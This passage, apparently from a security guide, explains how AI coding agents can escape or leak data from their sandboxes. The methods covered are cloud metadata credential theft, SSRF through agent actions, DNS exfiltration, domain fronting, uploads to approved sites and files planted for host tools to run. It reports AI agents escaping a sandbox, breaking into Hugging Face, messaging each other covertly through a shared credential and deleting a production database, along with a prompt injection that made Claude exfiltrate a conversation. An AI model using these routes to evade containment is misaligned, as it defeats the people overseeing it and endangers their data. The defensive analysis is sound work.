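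None of these results includes a success rate for escaping an up-to-date container, and all of them predate Mythos Preview. They still weaken the case for trusting a container merely because it has no publicly known flaw. That case is also weaker because OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, according to The Next Web, that its own models had escaped a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

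Updates still matter because known flaws are the easiest to exploit. If a model can find new flaws, it is more important to decide in advance what an escaped agent could reach, including files, networks and credentials.

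## How do cloud metadata services give credentials to sandboxed code?

Code in a cloud sandbox may not need to escape to get a valuable credential. The cloud provider's metadata service, available at an address inside the machine, returns the machine's settings and often temporary credentials.

Suppose the failing date test now runs on a rented virtual machine and needs sample data from the company's cloud storage. Cloud providers let the customer give the machine a role, which is a named set of permissions. A program on the machine requests the role's credentials from the metadata service and uses them to open the storage. The credentials expire, and the developer doesn't have to put a permanent password on the machine, where anyone who copied the disk would get it too.

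On both Amazon's and Google's clouds, the metadata service is at 169.254.169.254, an address that works only from inside the machine. Traditionally, a request from inside the machine needs no further proof of identity. Google Cloud's *View and query VM metadata* explains that a machine can query its metadata without additional authorization. This design made sense when everything on a machine belonged to one application, but an agent's machine also runs code that a model has just written and packages that nobody has read.

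The credential can grant much more access than the program that obtains it should have. AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata* gives the example of machines in a Kubernetes cluster on Amazon's cloud. The machines' role lets them attach network interfaces and look up information about the cluster, which the containers running on them usually should not be able to do.

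Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025) describes a more serious case, the ECScape attack on Amazon's container service, ECS. In ECS, containers with different roles can share one machine. A malicious container with a weak role gets the machine's own credentials from the metadata service and uses them to impersonate the program that manages the machine's containers. Amazon's control system then sends the malicious container the credentials of every container on that machine.

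### Amazon's two versions

Version 1 of Amazon's service answers a plain web request. This leaves it open to server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address that the attacker can't reach directly. For example, if a web application fetches pictures from links users supply, an attacker could supply the metadata address and read the credentials in the reply.

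Version 2 requires a program to first send a different type of request to get a session token, then include that token in a header on every later request. Most SSRF flaws let an attacker choose an address but not the request type or the headers. Frichette writes on the site Hacking the Cloud that version 2 also rejects token requests with a header that proxies add to forwarded traffic, so an outsider can't get a token through a misconfigured proxy.

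The token does not stop code already running on the machine, because that code can follow the same two steps as any legitimate program. An agent with a shell can run such code.

Version 2 also has a hop limit, which can keep the token from reaching a container. Every network packet carries a counter. Each device that forwards the packet lowers the counter by one and discards the packet if the counter reaches zero. The hop limit, which the customer can set from 1 to 64, is the counter's starting value on the reply that carries the token.

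Suppose the machine requires version 2 and has a hop limit of 1, and the test's container is on Docker's usual bridge network. The container has its own network namespace, so the host forwards its traffic as a router would. The container's request reaches the metadata service, which sends back a token with the counter at 1. Forwarding this reply to the container lowers the counter to 0, so the host discards the packet and the container never receives the token.

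If the container shares the host's network, the host doesn't forward the reply, so it arrives with its counter still at 1 and the container can read it. With a hop limit of 2, a bridged container would get the token too, because forwarding would lower the counter only to 1.

Latacora tested the three networking modes that ECS offers for connected containers, with version 2 required and a hop limit of 1.

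| Network mode | Could the container reach the service? | What blocks access |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | No | The hop limit, or a firewall rule on the host |
| awsvpc (the container has its own network interface) | Yes | A setting in the ECS configuration |
| Host (the container shares the host's network) | Yes | A setting that also stops the container from using its own role |

The awsvpc result is the most surprising, because AWS recommends that mode for its greater control over traffic. A team could use awsvpc as recommended, set the hop limit to 1 and still leave the machine's credentials exposed.

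The hop limit also does nothing if version 1 is still on, since version 1 needs no token. According to AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*, a new machine accepts both versions unless its launch settings, the account's defaults or the system image require version 2. AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports EC2 Instance Metadata Service v2* (2020) announced a default hop limit of 2 for managed Kubernetes machines, because a limit of 1 stopped containers from using version 2. AWS's *IMDSv2* gives the same default for the Amazon Linux 2023 image. A limit of 2 lets bridged containers obtain the machine's role whether or not they need it.

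### What Google and Microsoft do instead

Google's metadata service requires a fixed header on each request to show that the sender meant to ask for metadata. This stops simple SSRF attacks, but not code running on the machine or an SSRF flaw that lets the attacker add headers. A program can also request a token with narrower permissions than the machine has. This protects against mistakes in a careful program but not against hostile code, because the program chooses which permissions to request.

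*Introducing Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)* (Shaik, 2025) announced a stricter system for Microsoft's Azure cloud. A proxy inside the virtual machine identifies the process and user behind each metadata request and checks them against an allowlist. According to Ubuntu, the proxy then signs approved requests, and the metadata service rejects unsigned ones. Unlike Amazon's token or Google's header, MSP can distinguish an agent's shell from an approved program on the same machine.

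However, Microsoft leaves the system off by default. The proxy also relies on the virtual machine's kernel to identify the sender, so code that took over the kernel could probably bypass it. An attacker could still use a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw in an approved program to make that program request credentials for them.

### Credentials in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for running AI agents. Its Code Interpreter runs an agent's code in a Firecracker microVM, and AWS described the tool's sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external network access". Customers can give the interpreter a role so that its code can use S3, Amazon's storage service.

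Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* reports that code in this mode could get the role's credentials from the microVM's metadata service. AgentCore rejected submitted code that contained the service's address or part of its path, but this filter checked only the text, so rewriting the request got past it. The interpreter then returned the credentials to the caller as ordinary output.

Sandbox mode blocked most AWS services, so the credentials were of limited use inside the sandbox. They worked on the blocked services when used from outside, because the sandbox restricted the code's network connections but not the role's permissions. Such a theft may also be hard to spot, because AWS's logs do not record interpreter calls by default and attribute anything done with the stolen credentials to the interpreter.

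AWS replied that access to the metadata service was expected and that customers were responsible for limiting the role. It then published *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which warns that any code in the microVM can read the credentials, whatever the network mode. The reply is a reasonable description of the design, but the phrase "complete isolation" gave customers good reason to expect more. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that customers often gave sandboxed interpreters powerful roles because they trusted that promise.

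Unit 42 found that AgentCore's metadata service did not require a session token. This made little difference in Code Interpreter, which exists to run code. It mattered more in AgentCore Runtime, which hosts the agent's own program, because an SSRF flaw in that program could have given an outsider the agent's credentials. Unit 42 reported the problem in November 2025, and since February 14, 2026, newly deployed agents have accepted only version 2 of the metadata service, which requires a token.

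Unit 42 also showed that sandboxed code could send data out through DNS lookups, which turn a website's name into an address. According to BeyondTrust (2026), AWS first chose to change its documentation instead of fixing this, but blocked it on April 15, 2026.

The possible damage depended on the role's permissions, and AWS's AgentCore starter toolkit, which sets up an agent and its role automatically, granted very broad ones by default. Unit 42 found that the default role let an agent run code in any interpreter in the customer's account and download any container image stored there. The agent could also read other agents' stored conversations if it knew their memory IDs, and Unit 42 found one of those IDs in a downloaded image. An attacker who compromised one agent could therefore have reached all the others.

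AWS said these roles should "never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. Narrower default permissions would protect more customers than a warning, since people choose a starter toolkit to avoid writing permissions themselves.

BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* found the same credential design in four AgentCore products. In two of them, Runtime and Harness, a single permission lets a person run commands as root inside the microVM without going through the model, so the agent's guardrails don't apply. BeyondTrust also showed that someone controlling an AgentCore browser session from outside could alter its requests to meet the requirements of version 2 of the metadata service and read the credentials.

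### SSRF through ChatGPT's custom actions

The AgentCore credentials belonged to the machine that ran the agent's code. With server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker can instead obtain the credentials of a server outside the sandbox. Agent products are especially exposed because many let users choose the addresses a model's tools contact.

Custom GPTs are user-customized versions of ChatGPT, and their Actions feature connects them to outside services. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reports that Jacob Krut, an engineer at Open Security, found that ChatGPT did not properly check the addresses users entered. Krut used an action to query Azure's metadata service from inside OpenAI's systems. The access token available from that service could have given an attacker access to part of OpenAI's Azure infrastructure. OpenAI rated the flaw high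 severity and patched it quickly. SecurityWeek does not report the token's permissions, so it is unclear how much an attacker could have done.

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF* describes a 2024 flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building chatbots and agents. A token from the metadata service gave full read and write access to an internal database that a firewall blocked from outside access. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it. GCVE (2025) records a similar flaw, also patched, in the Actions feature of LibreChat, an alternative to ChatGPT.

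The product should check where each address leads and refuse internal destinations. Sending these requests from a machine with no cloud role would also be safer, because a mistake in the check would then expose no credentials.

### Blocking the address and narrowing the role

If sandboxed code doesn't need the machine's role, the best protection is to block its access to the metadata service with a rule set outside the sandbox, where the code can't undo it. The rule has to filter network connections rather than text, since AgentCore's text filter was easy to get around. It also has to cover every address the service uses, including the IPv6 address that Amazon customers can turn on. Latacora notes that Amazon's usual network firewalls can't block the service, so the rule has to be on the host. If nothing on the machine needs the service, the owner can switch it off.

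AgentCore customers don't control the host, but they can create a code interpreter or browser without a role. BeyondTrust points out that the microVM then has no credentials to leak. AgentCore Runtime and Harness always need a role.

If a role is necessary, it should permit only what the task requires. AWS gives the example of a role that can read and write files in a single storage bucket. It also advises against giving an agent more permissions than its users have, because they could gain those permissions through the agent. Narrow roles can help even after a break-in. One set of machine credentials that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face in July 2026 gave read access only to its own machine and container group.

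AWS also recommends short-lived credentials and conditions on their use, such as requiring requests to come from a particular network. A network condition could have made the credentials from Sonrai's test useless on an outside computer. A short lifetime helps less while the hostile code is still running, because the code can keep requesting new credentials.

### Proxies that add credentials

A credential-adding proxy, like the one Claude Code's web version uses for code repositories, runs outside the sandbox and attaches the real credential to approved requests. Code inside the sandbox never receives that credential, so an attacker can't copy it and use it from another computer or after the session ends.

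AgentCore's Gateway serves a similar purpose. It turns existing services into tools for agents and, according to AWS, handles outbound authentication. Sonrai recommends using it to give an agent a few fixed operations instead of a general role. For example, an agent might then look up one customer's order by number but be unable to list everything in the company's storage.

The proxy becomes a valuable target because it may hold credentials for many services. The proxy also has to make sure a service does not repeat the credential in its response. OpenAI lists "bearer reflection" among the ways its agents captured credentials in July 2026.

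Even a secure proxy can't prevent an agent from misusing a service it is allowed to use. If a proxy had attached PocketOS's token to every request sent to Railway, the agent could still have deleted the production database unless someone had written a rule against deletions.

Such rules are difficult to write because a service may have uses that its operator never considered. OpenAI gave its research agents a shared credential for downloading software packages, and they used it to leave messages for one another without exploiting any flaw. Hiding that credential behind a proxy would not have stopped them if the proxy had allowed the same requests. An approved service may also fetch other addresses for the agent, and a proxy that checks only the first destination can't distinguish this from normal use.

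## How does traffic get past a filtering proxy?

A filtering proxy allows or blocks a connection based on very little information. Suppose the malicious build script from earlier has read the developer's SSH key, and its sandbox allows network traffic only through a proxy. The script gives the proxy the name of a destination. If that name is on the allowlist, the proxy opens the connection and relays data in both directions, usually without being able to read it.

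Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS addresses. The program and the website set up keys in an opening exchange called the handshake, and only they can decrypt what follows. The proxy can therefore detect which site the program requested and roughly how much data it sent, but not which page, file or account the request concerned.

### How a proxy decides

In Claude Code, sandboxed programs send their requests to the proxy with the hostname of the destination site. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that the proxy relies on this hostname and doesn't decrypt the traffic to check it.

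Vercel, a cloud company that runs agents' code in microVMs, filters traffic without relying on programs to cooperate. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, describes how the host redirects every outgoing TCP connection through a firewall. Because the firewall runs outside the microVM, code that becomes root inside can't switch it off. The firewall reads the site's name from the Server Name Indication (SNI), a field the client sends unencrypted at the start of the TLS handshake. If the customer's policy allows that name, the firewall lets the connection through without decrypting it.

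Plain HTTP has no TLS handshake, so Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* documentation tells customers to allow it by IP address instead of by domain name. The firewall allows all traffic until the customer chooses a stricter policy.

In both designs the name comes from the client, which may be hostile code.

### Name lookups that bypass the proxy

In a DNS lookup, a program sends a site's name to a nearby server called a resolver to get the site's numeric address, and the resolver forwards the name to a server that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data through lookups. The build script can put part of the SSH key into a name under the attacker's domain and look it up, and the resolver forwards that name to the attacker. A name can hold only about 250 characters, which is enough for a password, but a large file takes many lookups.

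Mikhalev (2026), in *DNS Exfiltration From an Air-Gapped VPC*, tested DNS lookups on a private cloud network with no internet gateway and no public address. A container and its host machine could both still look up example.com, because every such network comes with a resolver that resolves public names. The lookups failed only when a DNS firewall, which refuses unapproved names, blocked them.

The sandbox mode of Amazon's AgentCore had the same gap until AWS closed it in April 2026. *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that code in the sandbox could send data out in its lookups and receive commands in the replies. This was enough to give an attacker an interactive shell in an environment that supposedly had no network access. The flaw was rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity.

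Before the fix, Amazon told customers to move to their own private network and recommended filtering lookups with a DNS firewall. Mikhalev's test suggests that the firewall was the essential part of this advice, because a private network with no route out can still leak data through its DNS resolver.

The remedy is to apply the allowlist to DNS lookups as well as connections. Vercel's firewall does this for policies that list domains, and its strictest mode blocks DNS entirely. But if a policy allows only IP address ranges, code in the sandbox can look up any name, even if all the ranges are private. A customer who has restricted a sandbox to the company's internal network would probably not expect data to leave through DNS lookups.

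Code can also bypass Vercel's domain rules by connecting directly to any address in an allowed range, without naming a site. A policy that allows every address therefore makes its list of domains useless.

Claude Code's Linux sandbox avoids direct lookups by giving commands no network connection except the one to the proxy.

### Names that don't match the destination

Many websites share servers, especially at content delivery networks, which serve sites on their owners' behalf. An HTTPS request therefore usually names the site twice, in the SNI and in the "Host" header inside the encrypted request. The server uses the header to choose which site to serve.

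A firewall that doesn't decrypt traffic can read the site name in the SNI but not the one in the HTTP Host header. Hostile code can put an approved site in the SNI and a different site on the same servers in the Host header, a technique known as domain fronting. If the provider accepts the mismatch, the request reaches a site that the policy never allowed. Vercel notes that many providers reject such requests, but its firewall doesn't block them by default. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude Code's proxy.

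The attacker needs a site on the same infrastructure as an approved one, so allowing hostnames on large shared hosts is riskier. Vercel recommends approving only specific hostnames whose servers host nothing else. Its firewall can also decrypt requests to a chosen domain and overwrite the Host header with the approved name.

The proxy itself can also misread a hostname. Penligent, a security site, describes a flaw in Claude Code involving hostnames that contained a null byte, which many programs treat as the end of a piece of text. If one part of a program stops at that byte and another reads past it, the proxy can approve one name and connect to another. Sandboxed code could use the flaw to reach hosts that the user's policy was meant to block. Anthropic has fixed the flaw and gave the fixed version as 2.1.88, but the researcher, Aonan Guan, gave it as 2.1.90, so the safe choice is 2.1.90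 or later. Software can avoid such flaws by rejecting malformed names and using the same parsed name for both the check and the connection.

In an attack called DNS rebinding, the owner of a domain answers DNS lookups with a harmless public address when the proxy checks the name, then with an address inside the company's private network when the connection opens. This can work even if every program reads the name the same way. Codex's optional proxy blocks names that lead to private addresses, but OpenAI acknowledges that this check reduces the risk without eliminating it. Full protection would require connecting to the exact address the proxy checked. OpenAI advises anyone who expects hostile DNS to add controls at a lower level of the network. Rebinding works only through a domain the allowlist permits, so it is mainly a danger with broad rules, such as Codex's option to allow any public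 site.

### Uploads to approved sites

A proxy can check the name correctly and still let data out, because many approved sites accept uploads from anyone with an account.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, a security write-up from October 2025, showed how data can get out through an approved site, using the tool Claude runs code with. The tool's default network setting, "Package managers only", allowed a short list of sites that included api.anthropic.com, the address programs use to reach Anthropic's models. A user asked Claude to summarise a document that contained hidden instructions. Claude followed them, saved the user's last conversation to a file and uploaded it to Anthropic's file service. The instructions supplied the attacker's access key, so the file went to the attacker's account. Each upload could carry up to 30 MB.

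Claude refused many versions of the attack's instructions, apparently because a visible access key looked suspicious, before the tester found a disguise that worked. The network filter would not have stopped the attack, because the traffic was going to an approved site.

Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. Five days later it said this had been a mistake and that such vulnerabilities were in scope. The second answer was right, because a user who chooses "Package managers only" has good reason to expect that files can't be sent to strangers. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the security company PromptArmor used the same route in Claude Cowork the following January. At least one Anthropic product therefore still had the problem more than two months after the first report.

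Embrace The Red suggests limiting the sandbox to the logged-in user's account. A proxy can't do this by checking hostnames, since uploads to the user's account and to the attacker's go to the same site. It has to decrypt the request and check or replace the access key. Vercel's firewall can replace the header that carries the key. In the attack on Claude, replacing the key would probably have sent the stolen file to the user's account, where the attacker couldn't read it.

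Developers' allowlists often include code hosts, package registries and cloud storage services, which also let their customers upload files. If the agent needs these sites only to set up the project, the operator can remove access before any untrusted code runs. Vercel lets customers make this change while a sandbox is running. Removing access after setup doesn't help when the packages' installation scripts are malicious, because they run during setup.

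### Approved services that fetch other addresses

Companies often let a sandbox contact a package mirror, an internal server that downloads software packages from public registries and passes them on. The sandbox can then install packages without its own internet connection. But an agent that can make the mirror fetch any address can reach the internet through it. OpenAI's models left a test environment this way in July 2026.

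GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that people usually judge each allowlist entry by what data could leave through it, and forget that the approved service runs software with flaws and connections of its own. For a package mirror, GitLab recommends blocking administrative functions, which a program that only downloads packages never needs, and limiting outgoing connections to the registries the mirror serves. It also suggests monitoring the mirror for unusual traffic, such as long connections or large outgoing transfers, and protecting any service that untrusted code can contact as if it were on the public internet.

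Services other than mirrors can also make requests on someone else's behalf. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports an October finding by the security startup AIR about how servers check certificates. A certificate is a signed file that a website or program presents to prove its identity. It can contain web addresses where the recipient can get more information, such as whether the issuer has cancelled it. AIR designed a certificate that code in Vercel Sandbox could send to an approved server. When that server processed the certificate, it contacted a second server controlled by the attacker, and this request carried the data out.

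In this attack, the sandbox connects to the approved server it names, and that server makes the forbidden connection. The sandbox therefore doesn't need to give a false name, as it would in domain fronting. Vercel's firewall would also have trouble spotting the client's certificate, because the current version of TLS encrypts it and the firewall normally reads only the unencrypted start of the handshake.

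AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman called the leak very hard to patch and said Vercel had asked for time because the fix was unclear. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the technique in an attack but couldn't rule it out. AIR sells security for AI systems, so it benefits from attention to findings like this, but the mechanism is plausible and doesn't require a mistake in the customer's policy.

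The owner of the approved server could stop the attack by not following addresses in certificates from unknown clients, or by restricting the server's outgoing connections. A sandbox customer usually can't do either. Having the firewall decrypt the traffic should help, because the firewall then opens its own connection to the server and doesn't have to pass on the sandbox's certificate.

Search tools can also fetch URLs for an agent. By default, Codex's web search returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of visiting live sites. OpenAI presents this as protection against prompt injection. It should also make leaks harder, since an attacker's site receives no request that could carry data.

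### A bug in an empty allowlist

Sometimes the proxy fails to enforce a correct policy. A bug in Anthropic's sandbox runtime, catalogued as CVE-2025-66479, left the network open when a policy listed no allowed domains. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 1.8 out of 10. That seems low for someone who left the list empty to block everything.

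Bugs like this can easily arise when software treats an empty list as an unset one. According to Vercel's documentation, an empty policy blocks all traffic, including DNS, and so does a policy that contains only blocked address ranges, which some customers might otherwise read as "allow everything except these".

The bug in Anthropic's runtime appeared only when there were no approved sites, so a developer who tested it by approving one site and trying another would not have found it. A useful test has to use the exact policy the sandbox will run with.

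The bug also mattered beyond Claude Code because other products use the same runtime. GitLab uses it to confine the coding agents on its Duo Agent Platform. If the runtime can't create its sandbox there, the agent's job runs without one and the log shows a warning. GitLab 19.6 introduced a setting that makes such jobs fail instead. Even with that setting on, GitLab can't guarantee isolation for projects that use their own container images, because those images supply their own copy of the runtime.

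### Inspecting encrypted traffic

To inspect TLS traffic, a proxy has to impersonate the website. It presents the sandbox with its own certificate for the site, decrypts the request and sends it to the real site over a second encrypted connection. The sandbox accepts the certificate only if it trusts the certificate authority (CA) that signed it, so the operator has to add the proxy's CA to the sandbox's trusted list.

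The proxy can then compare the Host header with the approved name. It can also tell downloads from uploads, restrict access to particular paths and check which account a request uses. These checks make domain fronting and uploads to a stranger's account much harder.

One risk is that anyone who obtains the CA's private key can impersonate any website to programs that trust the CA. Cloudflare (2026), another company that rents out sandboxes, limits this risk by creating a separate short-lived CA for each sandbox and keeping the private key outside the sandbox. A stolen key would then work against only one sandbox. Vercel also uses a separate CA for each sandbox and discards it when the sandbox stops.

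Inspection also breaks programs that keep their own list of trusted CAs, because they reject the proxy's certificate until someone configures them to accept it. Vercel can apply its domain allowlist to connections to Postgres databases, but it can't modify those requests and ignores any rules that would change them.

The proxy also sees passwords and private data in readable form, and it may hold credentials of its own. According to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*, the proxy that adds credentials in Docker Sandboxes had a flaw that could disclose keys to unapproved destinations until Docker patched it on November 30, 2026.

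Detailed rules create more opportunities for mistakes. In Vercel's firewall, a customer can write a rule that adds a credential only to requests for one path. Requests for other paths on that domain still go through without the credential. To block them, the customer has to add a final rule that rejects everything the earlier rules didn't match. Someone who misses this may wrongly believe the sandbox is limited to one function of the site.

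A proxy that inspects requests can also miss a secret, because hostile code can encrypt the secret before sending it or hide it in an ordinary-looking file. If an agent's job is to upload code to GitHub, the proxy can make sure the upload goes to the right repository, but it can't reliably tell whether the code conceals a password.

Inspection is most useful for domains that accept uploads or share servers with other sites, and adds much less for a site that serves only public files from its own servers. The sandbox providers Vercel and E2B decrypt traffic only for domains with rules that require it. This seems a sensible compromise, as long as customers remember that for other approved domains the proxy checks only the name.

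### Transitive reach

An allowlist shows what a sandbox can contact directly, but the sandbox's transitive reach also includes everything it can reach through services that an agent could take over. A service counts as taken over if the agent can make it fetch addresses the agent chooses, even if the agent can't control it in any other way.

To find the transitive reach, start with the destinations the sandbox can contact. For each one that the agent could take over, add everything which that service can contact, and repeat until there is nothing new to add. More formally, let C(x) be the set of things that x can contact, and let T be the set of services that the agent could take over. The transitive reach R is the smallest set for which

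C(sandbox) ⊆ R, and C(x) ⊆ R for every x that is in both R and T.

Suppose a company's sandbox can contact only a package mirror. The mirror downloads packages from the internet and uses a stored credential to save copies in the company's cloud account.

The allowlist has only one entry, the mirror, so the sandbox can reach nothing else unless the agent takes over the mirror. The agent could then go through the mirror to reach the internet and the cloud account.

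If staff disconnect the mirror from the internet and add new packages by hand, the sandbox's transitive reach shrinks to the mirror and the cloud account. The agent can no longer send the SSH key to an outside server through the mirror, but it can still tamper with the stored packages, which is serious if other teams install them.

However, this improvement depends on what the cloud credential permits. If the agent can use the credential to start new machines in the cloud account, and those machines have internet access, the agent can reach the internet through them instead.

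| Connections beyond the sandbox | Transitive reach if the agent can take over the mirror and use its credential |
|---|---|
| Mirror to internet, mirror to cloud account | Mirror, internet, cloud account |
| Mirror to cloud account | Mirror, cloud account |
| Mirror to cloud account, cloud account to internet | Mirror, cloud account, internet |

In the last case, restricting the credential to one storage folder would reduce the transitive reach, because the agent could no longer use the credential to start machines. Removing the mirror's internet connection has not reduced that reach.

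Cutting the mirror's connection to the cloud account instead would be less effective if the credential stayed on the mirror. The agent could copy the credential and use it over the internet, since cloud providers usually accept requests from anywhere. The company would also have to delete the credential or restrict it to an approved network.

The hardest part of this analysis is deciding which services belong in T. Any mirror may have undiscovered flaws, so a cautious designer would assume that an agent could take over any internal service that runs complex software. Assuming the same of every site on the internet would put almost everything within the agent's reach, which is another reason to remove the mirror's general internet access.

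An accurate graph must also include connections that the user never requested. GitLab's agent sandbox always allows four destinations in addition to the approved domains: the sandbox's own local address, the customer's GitLab site, the service that coordinates the agents, and host.docker.internal, Docker's name for the machine running the container. Through that name, the agent may be able to reach any service on the machine that accepts connections from containers.

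## How can files written inside the sandbox run code outside it?

Even if a sandbox blocks every network route, the agent can still edit the project's files, because that is its job. The developer's editor, Git and other tools outside the sandbox then read those files, some of which specify programs for the tools to run. An agent can therefore cause code to run outside the sandbox by writing only to files it is allowed to change.

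Suppose the malicious build script has no network access and can write only to the project. It adds a file that makes the editor run a command whenever someone opens the project, then exits. When the developer next opens the project, the editor runs the command with the developer's full permissions, so the command can read the SSH key and send it anywhere. The sandbox's rules don't apply to the editor, just as they don't apply to the Docker daemon, but a planted file can go unread for days.

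### Which files do host programs trust?

Each Git repository has a folder, normally named .git, that holds its history, settings and hooks, which are scripts Git runs automatically. Some of the settings also name programs for Git to run, such as a helper that reports which files have changed. Before version 2.5, Cursor did not properly protect these files, so an agent following injected instructions could plant a hook that Git would later run outside the sandbox. MITRE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026), the public record that cites Cursor's advisory, rates the flaw's severity at 8.1, while Intruder, a vulnerability tracker, lists it at 9.9. The two scores reflect the same damage but different judgments of how difficult the attack is.

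This can happen even if the developer never uses Git, because editors and coding agents run it in the background. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-19592*, Codex ran Git outside its command sandbox, without asking the user, to collect information about a repository. If the repository's settings named a hostile helper, Git ran that too. An ordinary clone doesn't copy these settings, so an attacker would have to deliver the repository another way, perhaps as an archive. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) dates the record to September 1 and rates the flaw 7.3. Two days later, *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* (Blake, 2026) reported that the company Manifold Security had found a similar weakness in the Git checks that several agents run at startup.

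The Antigravity editor is built on Visual Studio Code, which lets a project define tasks that run as soon as someone opens its folder. Lisichkin (2026) found in *A time bomb in .vscode* that Antigravity's file-writing tools blocked changes to Git's folder and several sensitive editor files but allowed changes to the file that defines these tasks. A task planted there ran outside the sandbox once the user restarted the editor and reopened the project.

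Python projects often have a virtual environment, a folder that holds the project's packages and a Python interpreter. Cursor's bundled Python extension searches for these folders and runs each interpreter to learn its version. The extension runs outside the sandbox, but the agent can write to the folders from inside it. In *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, Lisichkin (2026) had the agent replace an interpreter, and the extension ran the replacement.

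An agent's own settings can also start programs. Cursor accepted hooks written in Claude Code's format so teams could use the same automation in both products. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, found that a sandboxed agent could create such a hook and Cursor would run it outside the sandbox when the agent finished its turn. Cohen argues that designers easily overlook compatibility features like this one because they focus on their own product's settings folder.

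### Pillar's seven findings

The findings about Antigravity's tasks, Python interpreters and Claude-style hooks come from "The Week of Sandbox Escapes", a series Pillar Security published on July 20, 2026, which covers seven findings in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. According to Cohen and colleagues, in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later use. That description fits four of the seven well. In a fifth, in Codex, a command already running outside the sandbox planted the file. The other two, the Docker socket and Antigravity's default-allow profile, relied on services the agent could reach directly.

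Cohen (2026), in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, describes a fourth finding that fits the pattern. Cursor's macOS sandbox blocked changes to the settings file inside any folder named .git, but it didn't cover folders with other names, which Git also lets a repository use for its settings. The agent could create such a repository, and Cursor's Git extension would find it and run Git in it, which started the helper named in the settings.

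Codex treated certain commands as safe and ran them without approval and outside the sandbox. Fogel (2026) found in *GitPwned* that one of them, a Git command for displaying a commit, could also write to a file of the agent's choice. The agent could use it to change the repository's Git settings so that the attacker's program would run the next time the developer looked at the changes as usual. A sandbox rule that makes Git's folder read-only can't prevent this, because the command runs outside the sandbox.

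| What the agent planted | Program that ran it | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Python interpreter (Cursor) | Bundled Python extension | Fixed in 3.1.2; severity 7.7 |
| Git settings in a renamed folder (Cursor) | Git, started by the editor's Git extension | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Claude-style hook (Cursor) | Cursor's hook system | Fixed in 3.0.0; severity 8.5 |
| Git settings, through a "safe" command (Codex) | Git, the next time someone viewed changes | Fixed in 0.95.0; severity 8.6; bounty paid |
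| Editor task (Antigravity) | The editor's task runner | Accepted as valid but downgraded |

Official records confirm the main facts about two of the Cursor flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026) covers the Python interpreter flaw, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) covers the hook flaw. According to Mend.io's *WS-2026-0013* (2026), OpenAI changed Codex to inspect a Git command's arguments and settings and ask for approval unless the command only reads. The Codex flaw had no CVE as of July 21. Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, found no fix listed in Pillar's posts for either Antigravity report, although Google may have made changes that the posts don't mention.

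Google downgraded the two reports it received because an attacker would need to trick the user or get the user to trust a repository with hidden instructions. Pillar replied that trusting a poisoned repository is an everyday risk for developers, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Google has a point, because the reviewers who first received Fogel's report couldn't reproduce the attack when the model refused the instructions. Fogel replied that the same model might comply on another attempt, and that nothing in Codex would then have stopped the attack.

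However, if the sandbox lets commands write the same files, a malicious package's installation script can plant them without tricking the model. The difficulty of tricking the model is therefore a poor measure of how serious these flaws are.

Cursor fixed all the flaws Pillar reported in its product, but it handled a report from the security company Mindgard less well. According to The Hacker News (2026), Mindgard reported a related flaw in December 2025, and Cursor's bug-bounty program closed the report as out of scope. The program reopened it when Mindgard objected and reproduced the flaw, but Mindgard got no reply when it asked for updates in February, March and April. Plaskett (2026), in *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, also found it hard to tell which attacks vendors would treat as vulnerabilities and which they would consider "by design".

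### When the model's output sets the boundary

A program outside the sandbox can also trust the model's output too much. A model can specify a command's working directory, the folder in which the command starts. NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* describes a bug in Codex CLI versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 that let this folder determine where the command could write. If the model specified a folder outside the project, such as the user's home directory, the sandbox could make that folder writable.

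The flaw had a severity score of 8.6. A command could have changed the terminal's startup file, although the flaw did not affect the sandbox's block on network access. Version 0.39.0 bases the boundary on the folder where the user started the session.

Cursor later turned out to have the same kind of flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026) rates it critical and explains that the agent could even overwrite the program that starts Cursor's sandbox, so that later commands ran without a sandbox. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-50548*, version 3.0 fixed the flaw, and no exploitation was known as of June 25, 2026. Plaskett observes that vulnerabilities in one coding agent often appear in others because their makers choose similar designs.

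### Changes between approval and use

A time-of-check to time-of-use flaw occurs when something changes after a program checks it, and the program acts as if the check were still valid. For example, a developer reads and approves a test script, the agent then edits it, and the harness runs the new version under the old approval.

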